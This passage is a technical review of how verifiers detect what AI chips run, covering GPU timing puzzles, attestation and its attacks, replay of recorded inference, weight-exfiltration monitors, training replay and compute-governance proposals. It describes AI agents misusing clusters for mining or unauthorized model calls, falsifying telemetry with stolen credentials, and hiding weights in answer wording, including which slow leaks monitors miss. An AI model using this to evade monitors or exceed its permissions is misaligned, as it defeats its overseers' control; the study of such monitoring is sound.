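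On an older T4 GPU and an H100, the puzzles took longer when the GPU was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The clearest result came from the memory test, which placed 60 GB of random data in the H100's memory. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the computer's main memory. A model with 72 billion parameters was too large to share the GPU with the data, so the delay revealed that it was running.

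These delays are evidence that a GPU is busy, but not that it is training. The team ran language models only for inference and did not compare inference with training. It also set no thresholds and reported no error rates. Approved work slows the puzzles just as unapproved work does, so the method is best suited to a GPU that is supposed to be idle. The memory test could miss a job small enough to fit beside the test data.

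If puzzles run continuously, they increase the GPU's power draw and take computing time from permitted work. The memory test hardly slows other work, because the verifier runs it only at random moments, about once a minute on average in the experiments. But its data occupies most of the GPU's memory the whole time.

Timing can also help identify a chip that has no attestation key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports that many rented GPUs give customers no access to the maker's attestation. The paper presents a program that measures how long each part of a chip takes to reach different regions of memory. On one consumer GPU, this pattern of timings stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use. The pattern also distinguished that GPU from another, but the two were different products.

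To check location, they used the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light. If a message takes time $\rho$ to reach a machine and return, the machine is at most $\rho v/2$ away, where $v$ is the speed of the signal in optical fibre. With 168 measuring points, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. This could help enforce rules about where chips may be, but neither the pattern nor the location shows what a chip is running.

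### What trustworthy telemetry would require

Some of the tamper-resistant hardware and software that Rahman and Tajdari call for already exists in late 2026.

| Requirement | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected readings | Counters for power, memory and utilization | Protection from an administrator |
| A signed channel | Signed reports on the GPU's firmware and settings, and an encrypted link to the virtual machine | Signatures on the readings |
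| Verified monitoring software | Measurement of a virtual machine's software at launch | A monitoring program built for attestation |

The weakest part of workload classification is the GPU readings it relies on. Monfared and colleagues write that an administrator can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. A GPU in confidential mode signs a description of its configuration, but the description includes no history of its power draw.

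The software is closer to ready. A developer could put a monitor in a confidential virtual machine today, and a verifier could check its hash. But if the monitor got its readings from an unprotected counter, attestation would confirm only that genuine software had processed readings that might be false.

The difficulty is that only the chip's maker can protect the counters and add the signatures. The volume of data would be manageable. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 3 MB per GPU per day, compared with nearly 7 GB for the slowest setting of the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

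Nvidia might be reluctant to do so. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company opposes built-in controls that could remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. Signed readings would not disable anything, and a user could agree to them in advance, so the objection does not directly apply. But foreign customers might still distrust a chip designed to report on its own use.

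Protected telemetry also would not correct the classifier's mistakes. A signature proves that a reading came from a particular chip, but it does not help a classifier distinguish a disguised training job from inference.

### Forged reports

Someone who obtains a chip's signing key can make a machine appear to be running approved software while it runs something else, and could also forge signed telemetry.

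In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack that undermined the protections of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that it also breaks attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on confidential virtual machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

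Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Nvidia also excludes advanced physical attacks, according to Monfared and colleagues. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, and argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that protection against someone with physical access is exactly what these systems are supposed to provide.

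The attack also weakens some research that builds on these processors. For example, Schambach and colleagues assume their system can withstand an attacker with physical access to the server, but the system uses TDX, one of the technologies that TEE.fail broke.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that lets an attacker without physical access forge valid reports for any firmware version. A verifier therefore cannot rely on a report from one of these processors, even if it lists the latest firmware.

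Physical attacks are a limited concern for a company that monitors its own AI agents, because an agent can't open a server without a person's help and the company can control who enters the building. Attestation is most valuable if an agent obtains an administrator's credentials, because the agent could then falsify ordinary telemetry but should still be unable to forge an attestation report. Software attacks like the one on Milan could make such forgery possible, so the company would have to track which processors it can still trust.

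When an inspector checks a company or a state, the possible adversary owns the servers and has the tools and plenty of time to tamper with them. Intel and AMD explicitly do not promise protection against such an adversary, so the inspector would have to guard the servers, as they would when using a probe that measures electric current.

In the cloud, the usefulness of attestation depends on who is checking whom. Customers normally have only software access, so a provider can use attestation to check them much as a company checks its agents. A regulator checking the provider has the same problem as the inspector, because the provider's staff have physical access to the machines.

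## Re-running recorded inference

With attestation, the verifier has to trust a key inside the operator's chip. Recomputation avoids this because the verifier re-runs recorded work on its own hardware.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe how a company could check its own inference servers this way:

1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the versions of the model and code and the random seed that the software used to choose tokens.
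2. An isolated verification server picks logged requests at random and re-runs them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team looks into any large discrepancy.

This works only if nobody can alter the log or predict which requests the verifier will pick. The company also has to make sure that no answer leaves the data centre without a matching prompt in the log.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it. Because the verifier already has the whole text, it can feed in the prompt and answer together and get the model's prediction at every position from a single prefill pass. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill at 3 to 10 times the speed of decode. Using the recorded text also keeps the comparison meaningful, because if the model wrote a new answer, one different word early on could change everything after it.

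The verifier doesn't need to check much of the traffic to catch an operator who cheats regularly. If a share $p$ of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of $k$ records includes at least one false one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 requests has a 96% chance of including a false one, however many requests the operator serves. If only 15 records in a million were false, the chance would be about 5%. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, re-running the sample takes about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations. This is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation that Cankaya estimates for a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models.

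### Why honest results differ

The comparison is complicated because the same computation often gives different answers. Computers round after nearly every addition, and the order of the additions, which can vary between runs, affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and let $\oplus$ stand for addition followed by rounding. Adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in two different orders gives

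$$(100 \oplus 0.4) \oplus 0.4 = 100 \oplus 0.4 = 100$$

$$100 \oplus (0.4 \oplus 0.4) = 100 \oplus 0.8 = 101$$

The exact sum is 100.8. In the first calculation, each 0.4 is too small to change the 100. In the second, the two 0.4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change it.

GPUs keep more digits than this, but a language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. The GPU splits each sum among many arithmetic units and then combines the partial sums. How it does this depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size changes with demand, so the same prompt may produce slightly different numbers at different times.

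The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

An operator can prevent this by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released such kernels in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team later cut that loss to about 34%. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek claims the kernels behind its V4 models add minimal overhead. *BlockLock* (2026)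 instead fixes the shape of the batch.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether an operator needs special kernels at all. The experiments used unmodified copies of two standard inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs matched in every bit as long as five things stayed the same:

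- the hardware model
- the versions of all the software
- the number format of the weights, and the kernels that handle it
- the parallel layout, meaning how the model is split across GPUs
- the batch size

Most of the apparent randomness therefore came from missing information. An operator normally knows the first four items. Recording the fifth adds one number to the log for each forward pass, or a little more if the server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass.

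Individual chips made no difference to the results. In a test of seven GPU products, ten repeated runs on each gave identical results. Two versions of the A100 gave matching results, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their contents did not.

The exception was certain models whose weights are stored as low-precision integers. Cankaya traced the problem to a kernel in which many threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on details such as temperature and memory traffic, so nobody can record it in advance. Qwen3 8B's results varied with this kernel but were identical with another, so a verifier could require the second kernel.

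A verifier may not own the same GPUs as the operator. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates every rounding step of the GPU. It copies how each chip's matrix units group and truncate their sums, and the order in which each kernel combines partial results. It also needs the GPU's approximations of functions such as the exponential. For the exponential, Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table.

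The emulator exactly reproduced one of the two main parts of a Qwen3-4B layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the other part, attention, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared on an A100. It also matched a full pass through all 36 layers on short texts. The only remaining mismatch was on the H100 with 100-token inputs, where Nvidia's software selected a proprietary kernel and 37.9% of the values in one operation differed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) separately reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPU on a CPU without error, which makes the central part of Cankaya's result more credible.

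Emulation is slow, but checking only a small sample of requests keeps the computing load manageable. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 requests a day would keep about 3 server CPUs busy, and that imitating the rounding would take at least 10 times as many. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. However, several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya re-ran them on the same type of GPU.

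### Rounding as a fingerprint

If rounding depends on the hardware and software, it is also evidence about them. For example, an operator might claim to have answered a request on an A100 with a particular software version, in a batch of four. The verifier can work out exactly what that setup would have produced, and a mismatch means that some part of the claim is false.

The batch size is the most interesting part of the record for detecting unauthorized work. An agent or operator might add an undeclared request to a batch of declared ones, where it would take little extra time. The recorded batch size would then be, for example, four when the GPU had processed five requests, and the declared answers might be rounded differently than in a re-run with a batch of four.

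Hidden requests change the batch size, but they might not change the recorded results. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and that in prefill the batch size stopped affecting results above about 4,000 tokens. An operator might make replay easier by adopting kernels designed to ignore batch size, but these completely remove this way of detecting hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that a verifier might require kernels whose results vary with batch size.

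The fingerprint also needs an exact replay. Cankaya tested what happens if the verifier replays work on a different type of GPU and compares the results only approximately. The table shows the ratio of the discrepancy caused by a misreported setting to the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100. A value near 1 means the verifier could not detect the false claim.

| Misreported setting | Prefill | Decode |
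|---|---|---|
| Format of the compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Software for computing attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

A match is weaker evidence about the hardware than a mismatch, because different hardware can round identically. The H100 and H200 do, and Cankaya's emulator reproduces an A100's rounding on a CPU, although far too slowly to serve customers. Monfared and colleagues, who considered using rounding errors to identify a class of GPU, likewise say that this is not a secure binding.

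### Tolerating small differences

Exact replay may be impractical for companies that use many types of GPU and change their software often. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for this situation, a statistical test that tolerates rounding differences and checks for larger ones.

It relies on the way that inference software picks tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds random noise to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise. If $\ell_i$ is the verifier's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, the test calculates

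$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\hat t$ is the token that the verifier would have picked and $t^*$ is the one in the record. More than 98% of tokens matched in the experiments, which gives $\delta = 0$. If the two totals are 12.30 and 12.28, rounding could easily have swapped them. If they are 12.30 and 9.10, it almost certainly didn't. The verifier caps extreme values and averages $\delta$ over many tokens.

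Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured detection at false-positive rates of up to 1% with AUC, a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. When a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits, the AUC passed 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the KV cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

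The test performed poorly when the verifier had to accept outputs from several types of GPU as honest. In that setting, the basic version failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or a bug that affected one token in a hundred, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Giving more weight to rare large differences mostly fixed this, as did replaying on the same hardware.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the numbers a model computes internally instead of the tokens. The provider saves a compressed copy of these numbers as it generates each answer. Two tokens were enough to detect four-bit weights, and the verifier doesn't need the seed. But this version only shows that the model processed the text, not that it generated the text. Both versions require the model's weights, so a company can check its own servers, but its customers can't check a closed model.

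Rinberg and colleagues used the same test against theft. An attacker who controls an inference server could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding data in the wording of ordinary answers. To do that, the attacker has to choose some of the tokens, and replay limits the choice. If the verifier would accept any of the tokens in a set $A_t$ at position $t$, an answer that passes can carry at most

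$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits of hidden data. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this held the leak to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which it gives as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions.

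Either rate is a problem if a monitor raises an alarm at every suspicious token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that honest replays disagreed on 0.4–1.75% of tokens, but 41–87% of answers contained at least one disagreement. The paper also tested a monitor that raised an alarm at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' rule labelled dangerous. It gave false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed. This was a harsh way to use the rule, since Rinberg and colleagues had let each company decide how to combine the evidence.

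Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead collect evidence across answers, much as Kimpson and colleagues do with power readings. For each answer, they multiply a running total by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a disagreement too large for rounding to explain easily, and 0 otherwise. $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 200. Allowing for errors in estimating $q$, the chance that honest traffic ever sets it off is at most 1%. This guarantee no longer holds if the prompts or the software change after calibration.

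The new monitor caught every simulated attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to detect. On two models, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how fast they leaked data. On the two mixture-of-experts models, where honest replays differ more, it never exceeded 1.7%. The undetected leaks were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token or less, which may be too slow to steal a whole model but fast enough to steal a password.

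### Faithful records of unapproved work

Recomputation checks only recorded work, so re-running every request on ROME's servers would not have revealed the mining. Bounding the amount of unrecorded work requires a separate check, such as a power meter, and the bound is tighter if the verifier also re-runs the declared work.

Requests that an agent makes without permission are a different problem, because they may be in the record. In the RSIGym incident, the outside providers could have logged all 15 requests correctly. A replay would then have matched the logs, since the models did give those answers to those prompts. The computation does not depend on whose budget should have paid for the requests or whether the agent was allowed to use those models.

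The same applies to the agent's own output. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour, because the scheme looks for departures from what the model would normally write. If an agent decides to misuse a cluster, that decision is also the model's genuine output, so a replay would reproduce it.

Replay is still useful to an investigator, who has to rely on the log to find out what an agent did. If an agent or intruder has rewritten an answer to hide something, replaying the request would probably expose the change. It would not expose a false account name next to the request or a deleted entry.

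### Proofs that replace the replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check an answer without re-running the computation or seeing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves that the answer is consistent with those weights and the declared design.

Producing the proofs has been very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Those figures date from 2024, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a newer design meant for commercial services. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider can satisfy some of these proofs with much less computation than the declared model implies. Such a proof is therefore evidence that an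 answer is correct, but not evidence of how much compute the provider used.

### Re-running training

Cankaya's results cover only inference. Training also includes a backward pass, in which some standard kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order. Exchanging gradients between GPUs involves further sums, and errors carry over from each training step to the next.

Researchers have nevertheless reproduced training exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did so for two small models across three types of GPU, by calculating in higher precision and recording how the trainer rounded. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger run in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about four weeks, using software that fixes the order of every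 addition. Anyone can replay any step on a single GPU, or even a laptop, and compare it bit for bit with the published run. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software.

Reinforcement learning may also be reproducible. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the team that sped up the batch-invariant kernels extended them to a full reinforcement learning run.

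Other schemes accept small differences in return for lower overhead. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients from the original run with those from a replay of randomly chosen stretches. It sets the tolerance from measurements of honest runs on ten GPUs. The check added 14.3% to the computation and caught every attack tested. It wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches in the setup it was calibrated for, and up to 1.1% in others. It covers only cheating that visibly changes the gradients.

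In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay a few randomly chosen updates. This slowed training by at most 19% on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program that signs the records.

When a verifier checks only samples, the trainer must not know beforehand which parts will be checked. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer commit to saved copies of the model, then selects the segments to replay using a random number generated after the commitment.

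As with inference, an auditor who replays only a sample of training steps can easily miss a small change. Open-1B's training took about 85,000 steps, so replaying 100 of them gives roughly a 0.1% chance of hitting one particular altered step. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. They want many volunteers to replay different steps so that together the volunteers cover the whole run.

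The checks above apply only to declared training. To detect undeclared training, Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The verifier then checks whether a declared training run produced those weights, partly by re-running segments of it in a data centre that both sides trust. Weights from an undeclared model would not match any declared run. Scher and Thiergart thought this logging might take one to five years to develop. It could catch an agent that trained its own model, but probably not the one that repeated the researcher's Monday job on Tuesday night, because Monday's record would account for the weights.

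## Reporting rules and treaties that would rely on classification

Several schemes for governing AI depend on detecting when chips are training a model. Executive Order 14110 required US developers to report very large training runs. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers verify what their largest customers run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs but allow inference. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification for international rules on AI.

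| | Verifier | Suspected party | Scale | Tolerable error | What the suspected party reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | None named | AI developers | Training above $10^{26}$ operations | Not set | Its own reports on training, security and safety tests |
| Cloud proposal | Cloud providers | Their customers | Frontier models, with $10^{26}$ as the example | Probably below 5% | Identity, billing records and hardware readings, but no code or data |
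| Draft treaty | An international technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Member states and their companies | Ban above $10^{24}$, approval needed above $10^{22}$ | Not set, but unverifiable chips must be off | All code and data for training above $10^{22}$ |
| Six layers | Other states | States determined to hide violations | Thousands of chips for several months | Not set | Models, code and data, under technical protections |

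### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order on AI took effect in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Developers had to report any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations, along with the results of safety tests and whether they had trained the model on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second and a fast internal network had to report its location. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order included no way to verify what developers reported.

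A verifier would have had to establish that the chips were training, that they performed more than $10^{26}$ operations, and that all those operations went into one model. A classifier could help identify the type of work, and billing records could help establish the amount, but neither would show whether the operations all went into one model. Suppose a developer used $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations over a year. The developer had to report them if they all went into one model but not if they were split equally among ten, although the cluster's power draw could look much the same in both cases. A classifier also couldn't detect whether the training data included DNA.

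The high threshold made the task easier in one respect, because few companies could reach it. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of this size would occupy about 60,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days. At Nvidia's published 16-bit speed and the 34% utilization they assumed, just under 40,000 would be enough. Either way, a government with a reliable list of large clusters could narrow the search to a few sites before classifying any workloads.

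### Cloud providers as verifiers

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to do this narrowing. In their example of how it might work, a provider would:

1. List the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.
2. Record known workloads on each configuration, and use them to set simple thresholds or build a classifier.
3. Ask any customer who wants such a configuration to prove their identity and declare what they plan to run.
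4. Compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigate if they disagree or the result is uncertain.

Frontier training was expected to be recognizable from its tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilization, regular communication patterns between machines and limited internet traffic. Six cloud companies said in interviews that providers often collect this kind of information already.

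The evidence on classifiers was limited in 2024. One result Heim and colleagues cited was 95% accuracy at telling apart ten neural network designs, which is a different problem from separating training from inference. Errors could also harm customers. A provider that wrongly flagged 5% of 200 large customers who were not training would report ten innocent companies to the government. The investigation in step 4 should catch many of these mistakes, but it may require customers to explain confidential work.

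Providers would not read customers' code or data, and they could report a customer to the regulator only with reasonable grounds for suspicion. These restrictions limit the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it, because detailed hardware readings can reveal something about a customer's data and governments can compel companies to hand over what they hold. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work if asked. A foreign customer might reasonably prefer a provider in a country without such a reporting scheme.

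The proposal is weakest for developers that own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company, as many of those most likely to cross the threshold do. The verifier then has the same commercial interests as the developer it is checking, so the regulator could not rely on the provider's classifier alone. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

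### Runs split between providers

A customer could also try to stay below a threshold by dividing a training run among several accounts or providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit into small sums to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect it if they identify their customers and share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator.

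Their method begins with a coarse form of classification. For each job, the provider looks at the total number of operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. If all three exceed their thresholds, or the customer has declared training, the job counts as training. If only one or two do, it counts as potentially training. The software then combines the customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that run one after another and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. It calls for an inspection if

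$$\sum_i C_i \geq C_{\max} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{t}\sum_i C_i \geq R$$

where $C_i$ is the number of operations in job $i$, $t$ is the time the jobs took together, $C_{\max}$ is the legal threshold and $R$ is a rate too slow to train a frontier model within about three years. By then, Seferis and Fist argue, the rest of the field would have moved on.

With a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, $R$ is about $10^{18}$ operations a second, the output of roughly 3,100 H100s at 34% utilization. Anyone who used more would face an inspection, however they divided the work.

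This makes it hard for customers to evade the method by disguising their work. Fake activity can increase a job's operations, speed and bandwidth, but it cannot reduce what the training needs. This version flags heavy users whatever their work looks like, so Rahman and Tajdari seem to go too far when they say they think the defence against split runs would fail if customers could disguise training from each provider's classifier. A better classifier would help at the next stage, which is deciding which flagged customers are probably running inference.

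A compute threshold could flag many harmless customers. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of $10^{24}$ operations for a single job, which a thousand H100s would reach in about five weeks and a busy inference service would cross routinely. They accept these false alarms because they would rather inspect a harmless customer than miss a dangerous training run, and they expect inspections to be affordable because few companies would be involved. Heim and colleagues worry more about false accusations.

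The method depends even more on knowing who the customer is. It adds up jobs under one customer's identity, so twenty front companies would look like twenty smaller customers. Heim and colleagues say that reliably linking accounts to the people behind them still needs work. They also argue that splitting a run among providers is impractical because the next generation of models will need about ten times as much computation as the last, and a developer would have to find more than ten providers. But a run only slightly above the threshold could be split between two providers to stay below it.

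Sharing this information is also politically difficult because providers operate in countries with different laws. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is optimistic that a government programme for sharing information between cloud companies could stop a customer from hiding a training run among them. However, a programme run by one government might not cover providers abroad.

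Training methods that need little communication create another difficulty. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which separate groups of GPUs trained one model while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual. If a model has a trillion two-byte weights and trains for 100,000 steps over 100 days, sending all 2 terabytes of weights between sites at every step would total 200,000 terabytes. A 500-fold reduction would leave 400 terabytes, or 4 terabytes a day. That traffic would be noticeable in a training job that otherwise sends almost nothing, but perhaps not in a service that handles video.

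The experiments used only four servers and models with up to a billion weights, so Seferis and Fist doubt that the approach would work at the frontier. They acknowledge that their detection method would fail if data exchange fell almost to zero. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) are more concerned, and their *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists an increased risk of structuring among the likely effects of distributed training. Neither view rests on a test of the detection method, because Seferis and Fist present an argument and did not try their algorithms on recorded or simulated jobs.

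### A treaty that allows inference

Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the US order. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level by mid-2025. Developers could keep running those models but could not use more than $10^{23}$ operations to train them further.

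All clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. To train with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data, and both US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. The purpose of a classifier would be to find undeclared training on chips that are supposed to be running existing models, and Scher and colleagues describe telling these two uses apart as the starting point of chip monitoring.

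The low threshold leaves little time to do this. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. At the same rate per chip, a facility with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. A real run would use that many chips less efficiently, but a large inference facility could still complete a banned run in a small fraction of a week.

An inspector would have to recognize the type of work, because measuring the amount of computation would not be precise enough. Hidden work that used 5.9% of this facility's capacity, the bound that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated for a single GPU, could reach $10^{24}$ operations in about two days. The classification would therefore have to be reliable even when training takes up only a small share of the chips.

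Reinforcement learning poses another problem because the draft treaty counts it as training, but most of its computation may be inference, as in the ROME and Athanor projects. The definitions don't specify whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the threshold. If they do, a classifier that correctly labels the chips generating those attempts "inference" will miss operations that count as training under the treaty.

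One provision could make classification less important by letting the coalition restrict the bandwidth between chips, so that they can serve models but cannot efficiently train large ones together. Inspectors would then check cables and network equipment, which is easier than interpreting a power signal. This protection would weaken if training methods that need little communication improved, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on them.

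Scher and colleagues set no acceptable error rate, but their draft requires owners to switch off chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. Inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off. A classifier that often confused permitted inference with training could therefore force legitimate services to shut down. The draft relies on people for monitoring at first because Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and that dependable monitoring inside the chips might take another two to five years to develop.

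The thresholds would also need to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. After five years at that rate, matching the capability of a run of $10^{24}$ operations would take only about $4 \times 10^{21}$. Sixteen H100s could do that in three days, with no classifier monitoring them. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computation.

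Its permission for inference may become outdated sooner. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for running them to advance AI research much, and they warned that inference would need controls too if that changed. The Athanor campaign is a step toward that capability. If a treaty had to distinguish harmless inference from AI research, its verifiers would need to know what the models were working on.

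### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues want states to be able to verify rules about particular models, code and data, such as a requirement to pass a safety test before release. A state would first have to show that it has described its declared work accurately and that this work follows the rules. It would then have to show that it has no undeclared work in known data centres or at hidden sites.

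They propose six sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- work by national intelligence agencies

In the sensor layer, trusted computers would re-run samples of the declared work, and the sensors would help check that this work accounts for all the computing the data centre did. The label "training" would be a small part of the evidence, because many of these rules would also apply to permitted training.

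Ideally, each layer could verify compliance without the others, so an evader would have to defeat them all. If six independent layers each missed half of all violations, about one violation in 64 would escape every layer. Real layers would be less independent. A state that could silence its engineers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and one that broke into the verifier's equipment might compromise both the sensors and the network taps.

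Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. They still expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

### The law in late 2026

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require workload classification or to rely on its results. In the United States, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share that information with the government. Congress was then considering a bill, RASA, that would extend export controls to remote access to chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), rules under the bill could require providers to check that buyers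 and users were unrestricted or had a licence. Providers would then be checking customers' identity, not the type of computation they ran.

Under a newer US order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, officials test models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the order covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order does not depend on counting operations, and its framework for giving the government access to the covered models is voluntary.

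The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, but it relies on developers to notify the European Commission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such policies, criticizes them for assuming, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible.

Public accounts of official talks between the United States and China, including those in late 2026, mention no inspections, chip monitoring or workload classification to verify how either country uses AI chips. Heim and colleagues saw some foundation for cooperation in 2024, when both governments had signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to work together on reducing risks. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

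### The disagreement over relying on classification

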